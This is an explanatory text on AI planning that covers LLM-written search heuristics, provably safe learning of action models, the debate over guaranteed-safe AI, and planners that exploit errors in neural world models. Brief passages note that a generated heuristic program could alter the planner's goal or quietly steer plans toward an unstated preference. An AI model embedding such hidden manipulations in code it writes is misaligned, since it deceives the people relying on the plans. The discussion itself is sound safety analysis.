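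In Spanner, a standard test domain, a worker called Bob walks along a corridor to a gate and tightens the nuts there. He can pick up spanners on the way, but each tightens only one nut, and he can't walk back. Suppose the corridor leads from a shed past shelf A and shelf B to the gate. Each shelf holds one spanner, and the gate has two loose nuts. Every valid plan has seven actions: three walks, two pickups and two tightenings.

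Greedy best-first search keeps a queue of states, which at first contains only the start state. It removes the state with the lowest estimate and finds every state reachable from it in one action. If one of them satisfies the goal, the search ends. Otherwise, it adds the states it hasn't seen before to the queue and repeats.

The usual heuristic for this search is FF, which solves the delete relaxation from the first section and counts the actions in the result. In the relaxation, spanners never wear out, so one is enough for any number of nuts. If Bob picks up the spanner at shelf A, FF counts four more actions: two walks and two tightenings. If he walks on without it, FF also counts four: picking up the spanner at B, one walk and two tightenings. FF therefore gives both moves the same estimate, even though Bob can never finish without the first spanner. In a long corridor, the search can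 explore millions of states from which the goal is unreachable.

### Learning a heuristic by counting patterns

A heuristic made for a single domain can avoid such mistakes. *Return to Tradition* (Chen, Trevizan and Thiébaux, 2024) learns one from small problems that another planner has already solved. The true remaining cost of each state along an optimal plan is known, so a plan of seven actions supplies eight training examples, with costs from 7 down to 0.

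The method first turns a state into a graph. The graph has a node for each object and for each fact that is true or belongs to the goal, and edges connect each fact to its objects. Every node has a label, called a colour. All objects start with the same colour. The colour of a fact shows its type and whether it is an achieved goal, an unachieved goal, or true but not a goal.

In the paper's example, block *a* is on *b*, *b* is on *c*, and the goal is to have *c* on *a*. If we include only the facts about which block is on which, the graph has six nodes: three blocks, two true facts and one unachieved goal.

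Next comes the Weisfeiler-Leman algorithm, a method from 1968 for comparing graphs. In each round, every node gets a new colour that combines its old colour with those of its neighbours. After one round, the three blocks have different colours:

| Block | What its new colour stands for |
|---|---|
| *a* | On a block, and another block has to go on it |
| *b* | On a block, with a block on top |
| *c* | Under a block, and has to go onto another block |

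The method then counts how often each colour occurred. The first colouring gives 3, 2 and 1. The second gives 1, 1 and 1 for the blocks, and again 2 and 1 for the facts. The state is now represented by the list 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 1.

Finally, a simple regression fits a weight to each count so that the weighted sum is close to the true cost in the training examples. A block like *c* needs at least four actions, two to move the block on top of it and two to move *c* itself, so its colour would tend to get a large weight. The same weights work for any number of blocks, so the program can learn something about large problems from small ones.

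Training took less than 15 seconds and was up to a thousand times faster than training graph neural networks. Chen and colleagues also prove that, given the same graphs, this counting can distinguish any states that such networks can. But some different graphs produce the same counts, such as a ring of six identical nodes and two rings of three. Both methods therefore give the same estimate to states that differ only in this way, even if one is much further from the goal.

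More detailed patterns can distinguish some states that simpler ones can't, but they take longer to compute, and the search needs an estimate for every new state. *Weisfeiler-Leman Features for Planning* (Chen, 2025) compared many variants in over a million planning runs and found that the best settings favoured speed over detail. It also found no significant correlation between a model's results in training and its results in planning. One likely reason is that greedy search uses only the order of the estimates, so doubling every estimate would ruin the fit to the training data without changing the search.

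### A heuristic written by a language model

A language model can write a heuristic as an ordinary program. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) give the model a domain's PDDL file, the smallest and largest training problems, example heuristics for two other domains, some of the planner's code and a checklist of common mistakes. They send the same request 25 times, test each resulting Python program on the training problems, and keep the one that solves the most.

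The planner then uses the chosen program for every later problem in the domain without calling the language model again, whereas a language model that plans alone has to work through each problem from the beginning. Generating 25 programs with DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model, cost about 77 cents.

DeepSeek R1's program for Spanner goes through the loose nuts one by one. It assigns each nut the cheapest spanner that it hasn't already assigned, at the following cost:

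- If Bob is carrying the spanner, the cost is his distance to the nut plus 1.
- If the spanner is on the ground, the cost is his distance to the spanner, plus the distance from there to the nut, plus 2.
- If no spanner is available, the cost is 1,000,000.

The estimate is the sum over all loose nuts. The table applies it to the small corridor.

| State | FF | DeepSeek R1's heuristic | True cost |
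|---|---|---|---|
| Bob in the shed | 6 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 7 |
| At shelf A, spanner on the shelf | 5 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 6 |
| At shelf A, spanner in hand | 4 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 5 |
| At shelf B, first spanner left behind | 4 | 3 + 1,000,000 = 1,000,003 | No plan exists |

DeepSeek R1's estimates are too high because they count Bob's walk once for each nut, although he walks only once. This does no harm in greedy search, because the estimate still falls at every step of the correct plan (10, 8, 7, 5, 4, 2, 1, 0) and the huge penalty sends hopeless states to the back of the queue.

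### Results on 720 problems

Corrêa and colleagues tested the heuristics on 90 problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. Many of the problems were far larger than those used in training. In Blocksworld, the largest test problem had 488 blocks and the largest training problem had 29.

DeepSeek R1's heuristics ran in Pyperplan, a slow Python planner written for teaching. The table compares them with FF in the same planner, and with the Weisfeiler-Leman method and the additive heuristic in a fast C++ planner. The additive heuristic was the best of the six conventional heuristics tested in C++.

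| Domain | FF (Python) | Additive (C++) | Weisfeiler-Leman (C++) | DeepSeek R1 (Python) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 24 | 44 | 72 | 66 |
| Childsnack | 17 | 29 | 31 | 22 |
| Floortile | 10 | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| Miconic | 74 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Rovers | 28 | 33 | 37 | 32 |
| Sokoban | 31 | 33 | 38 | 30 |
| Spanner | 30 | 30 | 73 | 70 |
| Transport | 29 | 51 | 28 | 59 |
| Total of 720 | 243 | 324 | 371 | 373 |

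The fairest comparison for DeepSeek R1's heuristics is with FF in Python, because only the heuristic differs. R1's heuristics solved 130 more problems than FF did. The comparison with C++ understates how good they are, since FF solved 295 problems in the C++ planner, 52 more than in Python. The results also depend on which model writes the heuristics. Those from DeepSeek V3, which doesn't reason at length before answering, solved 283 problems, and those from a small distilled version of R1 solved 214, fewer than FF in Python.

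But 40 of the 49 extra problems solved over the additive heuristic came from Spanner, and the additive heuristic was ahead in four of the eight domains. In Spanner, each of the six conventional heuristics solved 30 problems, the same number as a search with no guidance. The small corridor may show why, at least for FF.

Both learned methods did badly in Floortile, where robots paint floor tiles and can't step on painted ones. A robot that paints in the wrong order can cut itself off from tiles it still has to paint. The heuristics probably failed to recognise such states early enough. Python's slowness can't fully explain the poor results, because FF searched fewer states there than DeepSeek R1's heuristic did.

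### Stronger heuristics in 2026

Better language models have since reversed the result in Floortile. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) repeated the 25-program method with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's heuristics solved 449 problems on the same eight domains, although each run had five minutes instead of thirty. In Floortile they solved 30 of 90, compared with 11 for FF. Sokoban remained difficult, with 30 solved compared with 29 for FF.

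They also tried giving the model more useful feedback than a score. They wanted a heuristic good enough for hill climbing, which keeps no queue and moves from each state to a neighbour with a lower estimate. This works if every state the climb can reach has such a neighbour and no such step leads into a dead end. They call such a heuristic "direct". A program checks for violations on the training problems and, at the first one, returns the state and the relevant estimates to the model for another attempt.

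One of these violations came from a Blocksworld problem in which two blocks had to swap places. The first heuristic estimated 4 at the start but 5 after either block was lifted, because it didn't count the blocks being in each other's way until then. The repaired version counted this from the start, so its estimate began at 6 and fell to 5 after the first move.

The method needed an average of 3.4 programs per domain instead of 25. With hill climbing, its heuristics solved an average of 623 of 900 problems in ten domains. The 25-program method solved 573 with greedy search, and FF solved 298. To test whether the feedback was responsible, Pereira and colleagues ran the same repair loop but limited the feedback to which problem the heuristic had failed to solve and how many states the search had tried. Those heuristics solved 412 problems with hill climbing and 573 with greedy search.

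Language models can also write heuristics that work in any domain. Gestrin and Seipp (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, had several models rewrite C++ heuristics over hundreds of rounds, keeping good ones as starting points for later rounds. The best result solved 368 of 720 test problems, while the best conventional heuristic solved 352. The lead is small, and Gestrin and Seipp chose which heuristics to highlight based on their test results, so some of it may be luck.

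The gains are less clear in numeric planning, where states contain quantities such as fuel. In *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics*, Tuisov, Vernik and Shleyfman (2025) asked language models for new heuristics for each problem. Depending on the model, these heuristics solved between 220 and 247 of 360 problems, while the best single conventional planner solved 217. A combination of six conventional heuristics solved 295, but the researchers had chosen those six based on their results on the same problems. In one domain, Pathways, each model's heuristics solved only 1 of 20 problems, while one conventional planner solved 13.

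### Why the plans stay valid

As in the delivery example, a bad heuristic can't make a plan invalid, even if it returns random numbers, because the planner itself checks that each action is applicable and that the goal is reached.

This assumes that a generated program only returns a number. DeepSeek R1's programs run inside the planner and can access its description of the problem, so a program could in principle change the goal. Corrêa and colleagues report no such case, and running VAL on the finished plan would detect one.

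The actions must also be correct. Tuisov and colleagues translated PDDL files into Rust by hand before searching. A mistake in translation could have produced invalid plans, so they checked the plans against the original files with VAL.

### Longer plans and lost optimality

A valid plan can still be unnecessarily long. In Miconic, the lift domain, DeepSeek R1's heuristic produced several plans with up to 1,500 steps, while FF's plans never exceeded 800. This is partly because DeepSeek R1's heuristic solved 16 more problems, but its plans also grew longer than FF's as the problems got larger. In Blocksworld, its plans were consistently shorter than FF's.

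A* is guaranteed to find a shortest plan if its heuristic is admissible, meaning that it never overestimates the number of actions remaining. DeepSeek R1's heuristic for the Spanner domain is not admissible, because it gives an estimate of 10 at the start of a problem that can be solved in seven actions. Testing can't establish admissibility, because a heuristic that doesn't overestimate on a thousand problems may still overestimate on the next one.

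Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, have a language model write a proof as well. The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, writes both the heuristic and the proof in Lean, a programming language whose checker can test mathematical proofs exactly. The proof has to establish two things for every problem in the domain that meets certain stated assumptions:

*h*(*s*) = 0 at every goal state *s*

*h*(*s*) ≤ cost of the action + *h*(*s*′) for every action that leads from *s* to *s*′

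Under the second condition, an action can lower the estimate by at most its own cost, so a whole plan can lower it by at most the plan's cost. Since the estimate ends at 0, it can't have started higher than that cost. DeepSeek R1's heuristic breaks the second condition on Bob's first walk, which costs 1 but lowers the estimate from 10 to 8.

LeanPlan's heuristic for Spanner is simpler:

*h* = *L* + max(0, *L* − *C*) + *D*

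*L* is the number of loose nuts, *C* is the number of usable spanners Bob is carrying, and *D* is his distance from the gate. The three terms are the numbers of tightenings, pickups and walks he still needs. At the start they add up to 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, which is the length of the shortest plan, and the estimate stays exact at every step of the small example.

The model produced a heuristic with a valid proof in all 13 domains tested, at an average cost of about $17 per domain. On 900 competition problems, LeanPlan solved 281 and Scorpion, a leading conventional optimal planner, solved 221. Most of the lead again came from the Spanner domain, where LeanPlan solved 72 problems and Scorpion solved 30, but LeanPlan also led without Spanner, by 209 to 191. On 270 problems in three new domains that the model could not have seen in public training data, LeanPlan solved 67 and Scorpion solved 51.

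These proofs hold only if their stated assumptions are true. A heuristic for Blocksworld might assume, for example, that no two blocks are directly on top of the same block. The planner checks the assumptions before each search and does not use the heuristic if one fails. This happened on 3 of 1,170 test problems, which were counted as unsolved. The checks also exposed an error in a Floortile training problem, which listed one tile as both occupied and clear.

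### When a heuristic prunes

If a heuristic only determines the order in which a greedy search expands states, the search remains complete as long as the number of states is finite. Many planners, however, discard a state whose estimate is infinite, because an infinite estimate means that no plan exists from that state. If that estimate is wrong, the planner can discard the only route to the goal.

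DeepSeek R1's Spanner program contains such a mistake. The worker in the example problems was called Bob, so the program looks for the name `bob` and returns infinity if that name is missing. If the worker were called Alice, every state would get an infinite estimate, and a planner that discards those states would report that a solvable problem has no plan.

As a simple safeguard, *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (Chen, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) replaces every infinite estimate with a large number, so the search reaches such states last instead of never. But real dead ends also stay in the queue. LeanPlan does prune, for example when too few spanners are left for the remaining nuts. This is safe because its estimates are proven admissible, so a state with a very high estimate has a true cost at least as high.

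Hill climbing can miss a plan even without infinite estimates, because it keeps no queue of other states to return to. With the FF heuristic, it solved 30 of the 900 problems that Pereira and colleagues used, compared with 298 for greedy search. Their direct heuristics prevent this failure on the training problems, but nobody has proved that they do so on all problems. In 2,700 test runs with these heuristics, hill climbing got stuck only once, in Floortile. A planner could remove the risk by switching to greedy search whenever hill climbing gets stuck.

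### Which valid plan comes out

Many problems have more than one valid plan, and the heuristic helps decide which one the planner returns. Suppose the delivery truck can take two roads of equal length to the village, and one of them passes a school. The dispatcher would want trucks to avoid the school, but nobody has written this in the PDDL file. If the heuristic gives slightly lower estimates on the school road, greedy search will take that road for every delivery, and VAL will accept every plan. So the search order can affect safety, even though it can't make a plan invalid.

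An optimal planner has the same problem. When several plans share the lowest cost, the search order still decides which one the planner finds first. And if the school road were shorter, the planner would always choose it.

The effect of a heuristic depends on how much choice the domain leaves the planner. *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026) studied planners that use fixed methods to break a large task into smaller ones. In the Towers domain, at most one method applies in any state, so the heuristic makes no difference. In two other domains, Barman and Rover, the best heuristics led to plans of different lengths.

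It also depends on what information the heuristic can use. The Weisfeiler-Leman method ignores names, so it gives the two roads the same estimates if the file describes them in the same way. A program written by a language model can read names, as the search for `bob` shows. It could give `school` and `farm` different estimates by accident, or because somebody wanted traffic on a particular road. Because the same program serves every problem in the domain, even a slight preference could affect thousands of deliveries. These studies don't test for this possibility, since they compare the returned plans by length or cost and don't check for preferences missing from the file.

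The dispatcher's best protection is to add the preference to the file. If the drive action requires a road without a school, the planner can't use the school road, and VAL would reject any plan that did. Giving the school road a higher cost is more flexible, but it works reliably only with a planner that minimises cost. Greedy search could still return a plan that uses the school road, and LeanPlan doesn't yet support actions with different costs. For preferences nobody has thought to write down, the planner could return several different plans, giving a person a chance to notice that one passes a school.

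## Learned action models that permit only safe plans

A bad action model, unlike a bad heuristic, can make a planner return a plan that fails, like the drive over the closed bridge in the first section. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) proposes a way to learn action models from logs without allowing such plans. The method assumes the worst about anything that can't be determined from the logs. It is meant for settings where a failed action is unacceptable, such as drug delivery by tiny robots inside a patient's body.

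The method, now called safe action model (SAM) learning, uses only records of plans that worked. A record, or trajectory, lists the facts that held before and after each action.

### Learning the drive action from three trips

SAM learning starts with a model in which an action has no effects and requires every fact to be both true and false, so the action can never be used. After each observation of the action succeeding, it removes the preconditions that were not met. For example, if a fact was false before a successful drive, driving can't require that fact to be true. It also adds any change to a fact during the drive as an effect of driving.

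Suppose the log records seven facts about each drive, and the truck has made three trips.

| Fact before the drive | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 | Learned precondition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck is at the starting place | True | True | True | Must be true |
| Truck is at the destination | False | False | False | Must be false |
| A road leads to the destination | True | True | True | Must be true |
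| The road is open | True | True | True | Must be true |
| It is daytime | True | True | True | Must be true |
| The truck is empty | True | False | False | Dropped after trip 2 |
| The road is dry | True | True | False | Dropped after trip 3 |

After the first trip, the learned action has seven preconditions, so it allows only an empty truck on a dry road by day. The second trip reduces them to six and the third to five. The learned effects are that the truck is at the destination and no longer at the starting place.

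The real action needs only three of the five remaining preconditions. One of the two extra conditions, that the truck not be at the destination, is harmless because a truck can't be in two places at once. The other, that it be daytime, makes a planner using this model report that no plan exists for a night delivery. One recorded night trip would remove this condition, but the recording would have to come from another source, such as a human driver, because the planner's own plans never include driving at night.

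The planner also avoids the closed bridge, although no truck has ever got stuck there. All three trips used open roads, so the method keeps an open road as a condition for driving.

### Why the plans also work in reality

The safety theorem is that any plan valid in the learned model is also valid in the real one. To prove it, let P and E be an action's real preconditions and effects, and let P′ and E′ be the learned ones.

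1. P′ contains all of P. Every recorded action succeeded, so its real preconditions were true each time, and the method never removed them.
2. E′ contains only members of E, because facts change only through an action's effects.
3. Any real effect missing from E′ is in P′. The fact was true after every recorded action, because it is an effect. Nobody saw it change, so it was also true before every one, and the method kept it as a precondition.

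If the learned model allows an action in some state, the real action is therefore applicable there too. The learned and real actions also lead to the same next state, because any effect the method missed is already true before the action. The same reasoning applies to each step, so the whole plan can be executed and reaches the goal.

Suppose driving a truck switches on its headlights, but they were already on before every recorded trip. The method doesn't learn this effect. Its prediction is still correct, because it requires the headlights to be on before the truck leaves.

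Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, also prove that no safe method can allow more actions from the same records. Each remaining precondition might be real, so dropping it could permit an action that fails. SAM learning is therefore incomplete, meaning that it may return no plan for a problem that has one. A less cautious learner can instead return a plan that fails.

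The theorem assumes that actions have fixed effects, that the records are complete and free of errors, and that the language can express the real rules. In the basic method, those rules must be simple lists of facts that have to be true or false. The logs in the first section didn't record road closures, so SAM learning would have made the same mistake with them, because it can't keep a precondition that it has no fact for.

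### How much data is enough

The 2017 method learned each concrete action separately, so a trip from the depot to the farm taught it nothing about driving from the farm to the mill. Juba and colleagues learn one general drive action with the truck and the two places as parameters. They show that the method needs at most

*m* = (2*N* ln 3 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

trajectories, where *N* counts the ways in which the domain's facts can apply to its actions' parameters. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned model then fails on at most a fraction ε of solvable problems.

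In their example, a small logistics domain with *N* = 6, setting both ε and δ to 5% gives 324 trajectories. The formula is based on counting possible models. Each of the six combinations has three options as a precondition (required true, required false or ignored) and three similar options as an effect, which makes 3¹² = 531,441 models. A model too strict for more than 5% of plans has less than a 0.95³²⁴ chance, or about 6 in 100 million, of remaining consistent with all 324 trajectories. Summed over all the possible models, the chance of ending up with such a model stays below 5%.

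The number of places doesn't appear in this formula, but it does affect Stern and Juba's earlier bound. For one truck and one package, that bound is about 7,300 trajectories with three places and about 149,000 with ten.

Unlike the safety theorem, the data bound assumes that future problems resemble the recorded ones. If all 324 trajectories come from daytime deliveries, the company can expect to solve most daytime problems but may not be able to solve any at night. The plans it does get are safe in either case.

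In practice, the method often needs far less data. Juba and colleagues tested it on 12 domains from planning competitions and compared it with FAMA, which finds a model consistent with the records but doesn't guarantee safety. Both recovered the real model every time. SAM learning needed a single trajectory in 11 domains and two in the twelfth, Parking. On the largest Floortile problem it needed 16 observed actions, while FAMA needed 52. These records were tidier than a real company's logs would be, because they came from a planner running in a simulated world, with no errors and only the facts that the domain's designers had thought relevant.

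### Quantities, hidden facts and noise

*Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to quantities such as fuel. If an action has worked on a farm with 1 worker and with 11, and the real condition is a linear inequality, the action must also work with any number in between. The learned model would forbid the action with 12 workers, even if the real condition requires only at least one. With several quantities, the learned precondition is the convex hull of the observed points, the smallest region without dents that contains them all.

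They compared this approach with PlanMiner, which fits formulas to the data without a safety guarantee. In the Farmland domain, when PlanMiner's model allowed an action, the action was actually forbidden 43% of the time. In a domain with aeroplanes, refuelling should set the fuel to the tank's capacity, but PlanMiner learned that it adds the full capacity to the fuel already there. A planner using that model could send a plane on a flight it doesn't have the fuel for.

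The safe models never allowed a forbidden action, but they were much more restrictive. In the Depots domain, they allowed actions in at most 36% of the states where the real actions were possible, while PlanMiner's models allowed them in all of these states after two trajectories. More data doesn't always make the safe models less restrictive. In a Minecraft domain where the goal is to make a pogo stick, every recorded action happened before the agent had one, so the learned actions all require not having a pogo stick. The agent can still plan to make its first pogo stick, but not a second.

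Mordoch and colleagues show that a data bound like the one above is impossible for some numeric conditions, even one as simple as *x* ≤ *y*. A learner can stay safe with such a condition, but no fixed number of trajectories guarantees that it will solve most problems.

To handle hidden facts, Le, Juba and Stern (2024), in *Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability*, use an observation of a fact only if the fact is visible both before and after the action. Otherwise the method could drop a precondition without knowing whether the action changes that fact. If each fact is visible half the time, independently, both values are visible in a quarter of cases, so the bound on the data needed becomes four times as large. If a fact is always hidden, the method never allows the action. That is frustrating but safe, whereas there is no warning when the language omits a fact altogether.

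Noise is more serious, because the method never restores a precondition it has dropped. If one log entry wrongly lists a road as closed while a truck is driving along it, the method drops the `open` condition, and the planner may send the next truck to the bridge. With an error rate of one in a thousand, there is a 63% chance of at least one such entry in 1,000 trips. Juba and colleagues expect that the method could handle random errors at known rates, but its guarantee would then hold only with high probability. They think safe learning is impossible if the world itself is also random and the error rates are unknown and differ between facts, because nobody can distinguish a real precondition with a faulty sensor from a fact that merely tends to accompany the action.

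Other extensions relax the assumption of simple, fixed effects. Juba and Stern (2022), in *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds*, aim for plans that reach the goal about as often as the recorded behaviour did. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) covers actions whose effects depend on the state.

Some methods from 2026 can learn from messier data. The robot learner in *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) selects informative actions to try and favours simple explanations. In simulation, its task completion rate fell only gradually as noise rose from zero to 40%, while the rates of competing methods dropped sharply. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces* (2026) and *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability*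 (2026) present methods that learn from images instead of lists of facts. A company would then not have to log every fact, but something has to recognise the facts in the images, and a recognition error has the same effect as a wrong log entry. A high completion rate is useful evidence, but it doesn't replace the theorem when a single failure is unacceptable.

### Models that fit the data, and repaired models

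Most methods for learning action models look for one that agrees with the records. Juba and colleagues show that this guarantees little. A model with the correct effects but no preconditions agrees with every recorded successful plan, because none of those plans broke a rule, but it would also allow the truck to drive over the closed bridge.

A permissive model can still be useful alongside a safe one. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) describes how to learn both a sound model, which allows only plans that work, and a complete model, which allows every plan that works. If there is a plan under the sound model, the truck can leave. If there is none even under the complete model, the problem is unsolvable. For the night delivery, there would be a plan only under the complete model, so the dispatcher would know that the records aren't enough to determine whether the delivery is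 possible.

Model repair starts from an existing model instead of an empty one. *A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning* (Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati, 2025) defines it as changing a model until it meets given constraints. For example, a constraint may require that a certain problem has a solution, or that a plan that failed in reality no longer counts as valid. Several methods search for the fewest changes. Others ask a language model why the plan failed and update the preconditions based on the answer.

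Suppose the faulty drive action has sent a truck to the bridge, and a repair program has to exclude that plan. Adding the `(open ?from ?to)` precondition would exclude it with one change. But so would adding `(open ?to ?from)`, which requires an open road back. Because every road in the example is one-way, the truck could then never move. A second constraint, that the plan over the long road must stay valid, rules out this repair.

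A few well-chosen plans can correct a model with much less data than learning one from scratch. But the repaired model is only sure to handle the plans used to repair it, and in this case the repair came only after the truck got stuck. Bercher and colleagues note that most methods minimise the number of changes because this is easy to measure, although the smallest repair may not give the best model.

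### Can a guarantee rest on a model of the world?

SAM learning gives a real guarantee about a world that somebody has already divided into the right facts. Whether anything similar could work for powerful AI systems in the open world is a matter of dispute. The best-known proposal is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, which has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
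- A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The proof can establish a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. A shield is a small example of this scheme, with its rule as the specification and its model of the cart as the world model. The proposal would extend the scheme to systems whose effects are much harder to describe. Its supporters argue that, as with admissible heuristics, testing can't replace a proof.

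Critics doubt that anyone can write the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs about the physical world are only as good as the approximations they start from. He discusses a machine that synthesises DNA. Proving that it can never make a dangerous virus would require a model of what any sequence might do inside a human body, which biologists are nowhere near having.

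The model that Dalrymple and colleagues require can be deliberately vague, as long as it includes whatever might really happen. The shield's model, for example, let the cart move in any direction. SAM learning is similarly cautious, forbidding an action wherever its outcome is uncertain. For the DNA machine, a cautious rule might allow only sequences from an approved list, which needs no theory of the human body. But cautious rules also block useful actions, and they block more of them the less we know. The approved list would exclude most new medicines, and a company might switch off a safeguard that blocks much of its work.

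Vagueness also helps only with uncertainties that somebody has thought of. If nobody recorded road closures, a planner can't be cautious about them. While running, a system could compare its observations with the model's predictions and switch to a simple backup controller when they disagree. This would catch many modelling errors, but sometimes too late, as when the system detects that the bridge is closed only after the truck has reached the river.

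Learning the world model would save a lot of work, but it makes the proof harder to trust. People can read a symbolic model such as the learned drive action, and a dispatcher might well notice the odd daytime condition but would be less likely to notice a missing one. With a neural world model, they can't read the rules. Even a flawless proof about such a network might not hold in the real world, because the network's predictions could be wrong.

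The specification is a separate problem, because nobody has a mathematical definition of harm, and a system that follows an incomplete list of forbidden outcomes may cause a harm that isn't on it. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a specification doesn't have to capture everything people value, and that a narrow task may need only a few rules. This is convincing for a warehouse robot that must not hit anyone, but much less so for a general assistant that gives advice, writes software and negotiates contracts, because no short list would cover all the harms it could cause.

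The guarantee is therefore most credible where people control the environment as well as the model. Juba and colleagues consider their assumptions reasonable for video games and for warehouses with reliable sensors. The owner of such a warehouse can decide which facts matter, measure them and keep out most of what the model omits. Nothing comparable limits what an AI system encounters on the open internet, and neither the work on SAM learning nor the 2024 proposal has yet shown how to set such limits.

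## Planning inside a neural world model

SAM learning starts from a list of facts that someone has chosen, but a robot watching a table through a camera has only images, and nobody has written a PDDL file describing how a cup tips when a gripper touches its rim. The robot's planner can instead use a world model that has learned from recordings how each movement changes the scene. However, the rules of Go protected MuZero by limiting it to legal moves, and a robot has no such protection because its arm carries out whatever command it receives.

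A plan checker like VAL can't reject a plan that relies on an error in the world model, because it would need an exact description of the table to find the error.

### The cross-entropy method

A classical planner chooses from a finite list of actions, but a robot can move its hand any distance in any direction. The usual planner for this case is the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples plans at random and gradually narrows the sampling. Suppose a gripper has two moves to reach a cup 10 cm to its right. CEM draws six random plans, predicts where each one ends, and scores it by the squared distance from there to the cup.

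| Plan | First move (cm) | Second move (cm) | Predicted end | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 5 | 25 |
| B | −4 | 1 | −3 | 169 |
| C | 6 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| D | 0 | −5 | −5 | 225 |
| E | 2 | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| F | −1 | 4 | 3 | 49 |

The planner keeps the two best-scoring plans, C and E, which average out to two moves of 4 cm each. It then samples six new plans around this average, with the same spread as C and E. The average already ends at 8 cm, and over further rounds the samples get closer to the cup and to each other. After the last round, the planner returns the final average as its plan. In the studies below, a plan typically has 25 or 30 actions, and a full search scores 300 plans in each of 30 rounds, or 9,000 in total.

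For a real robot, the goal is usually a photograph of the desired result. An image encoder, a network trained earlier on a large collection of images or videos, turns the photograph into a list of numbers *z*(goal). The world model predicts the same kind of list for the end of each plan, *ẑ*(end), and the cost is the distance between the two, for example

*c* = ‖*ẑ*(end) − *z*(goal)‖²

The robot then carries out the first action or the first few, takes a new picture and plans again. Engineers call this cycle model predictive control.

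### Robots that plan towards a photograph

One world model can serve every goal that a photograph can show, whereas a policy learned by reinforcement learning usually needs a reward for each task and a lot of practice. In *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained world models without rewards, using only recorded movements, many of them random. They tested the models in simulators on 50 problems per task. In Wall, a dot has to get from one room to another through the only door, and the planner succeeded in 96% of problems. In Push-T, a round pusher has to move a T-shaped block into a given position, and the planner succeeded in 90%. DreamerV3, an earlier world model trained on the same recordings, solved 100% of the problems in Wall but only 30% in Push-T.

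Zhou and colleagues also tried replacing CEM with gradient descent, which uses the network's derivatives to improve a plan. When each method planned only once and received no new pictures, gradient descent solved 28% of the Push-T problems and CEM solved 86%.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes tests on real robot arms in two labs absent from the training data. Its world model, V-JEPA 2-AC, learned from less than 62 hours of robot video. The table compares it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded demonstrations instead of planning. Each figure for handling an object comes from 20 attempts.

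| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

For picking up and placing an object, the robot also got two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. This help may explain why the task looks easier than grasping alone. Planning took 16 seconds per action, so planning the 18 actions of a pick-and-place took almost five minutes. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well, and they capped each movement at about 13 cm because the training data contained few larger ones.

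Newer systems have improved on some of this. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), which represents a scene as separate objects, reports 86.1% success on 108 tasks for a simulated arm, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1. *RoboJEPA* (2026) tests pick-and-place on a real arm with only a picture of the final state as the goal. Someone still has to stage that picture by running the arm through a fixed motion and placing the object by hand.

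### Plans that get worse as the search continues

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran CEM with DINO-WM on 148 Wall problems and, after every round of each search, executed the current plan in the simulator from the original starting point. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and to 28% when they extended the search to 60. The predicted cost kept falling throughout, so the planner scored its plans as better even after their success rate began to drop.

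The reason is the selection effect from the first section, which grows stronger as the remaining plans become more alike. In an early round, some plans end near the door and others in the wrong corner, and even a rough model can rank them. Later, most of the obviously bad plans are gone, and the predicted differences among the rest come largely from the model's error. Tian and colleagues measured this by executing 50 candidate plans from a given round. On average, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two plans also appeared in their true costs at round 10, but only 44% did at round 20.

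A plan is called adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when executed. The name comes from adversarial examples, which are images optimised until a classifier mislabels them with high confidence. It took a trained opponent to find KataGo's weakness, whereas here the planner finds the model's weakness during ordinary planning.

A planner's adversarial rate is the share of problems solved in at least one round that its final plan fails to solve. On Wall, CEM solved 122 problems in at least one round, but its final plans failed on 64 of them, a rate of 52%. Tian and colleagues measured the rate for 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. It was between 14% and 68% in seven of them and at most 8% in the other six.

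The rate somewhat overstates how much a long search harms the planner, because it compares the final plan with the best of 30 plans, chosen with hindsight. In Cube, where a simulated arm moves a cube, the rate is 16%, but success fell only from 68% in the best round to 64% at the end. Problems that the planner solved only later must have offset many of the ones it lost. On Wall, the decline in success is too large to explain this way.

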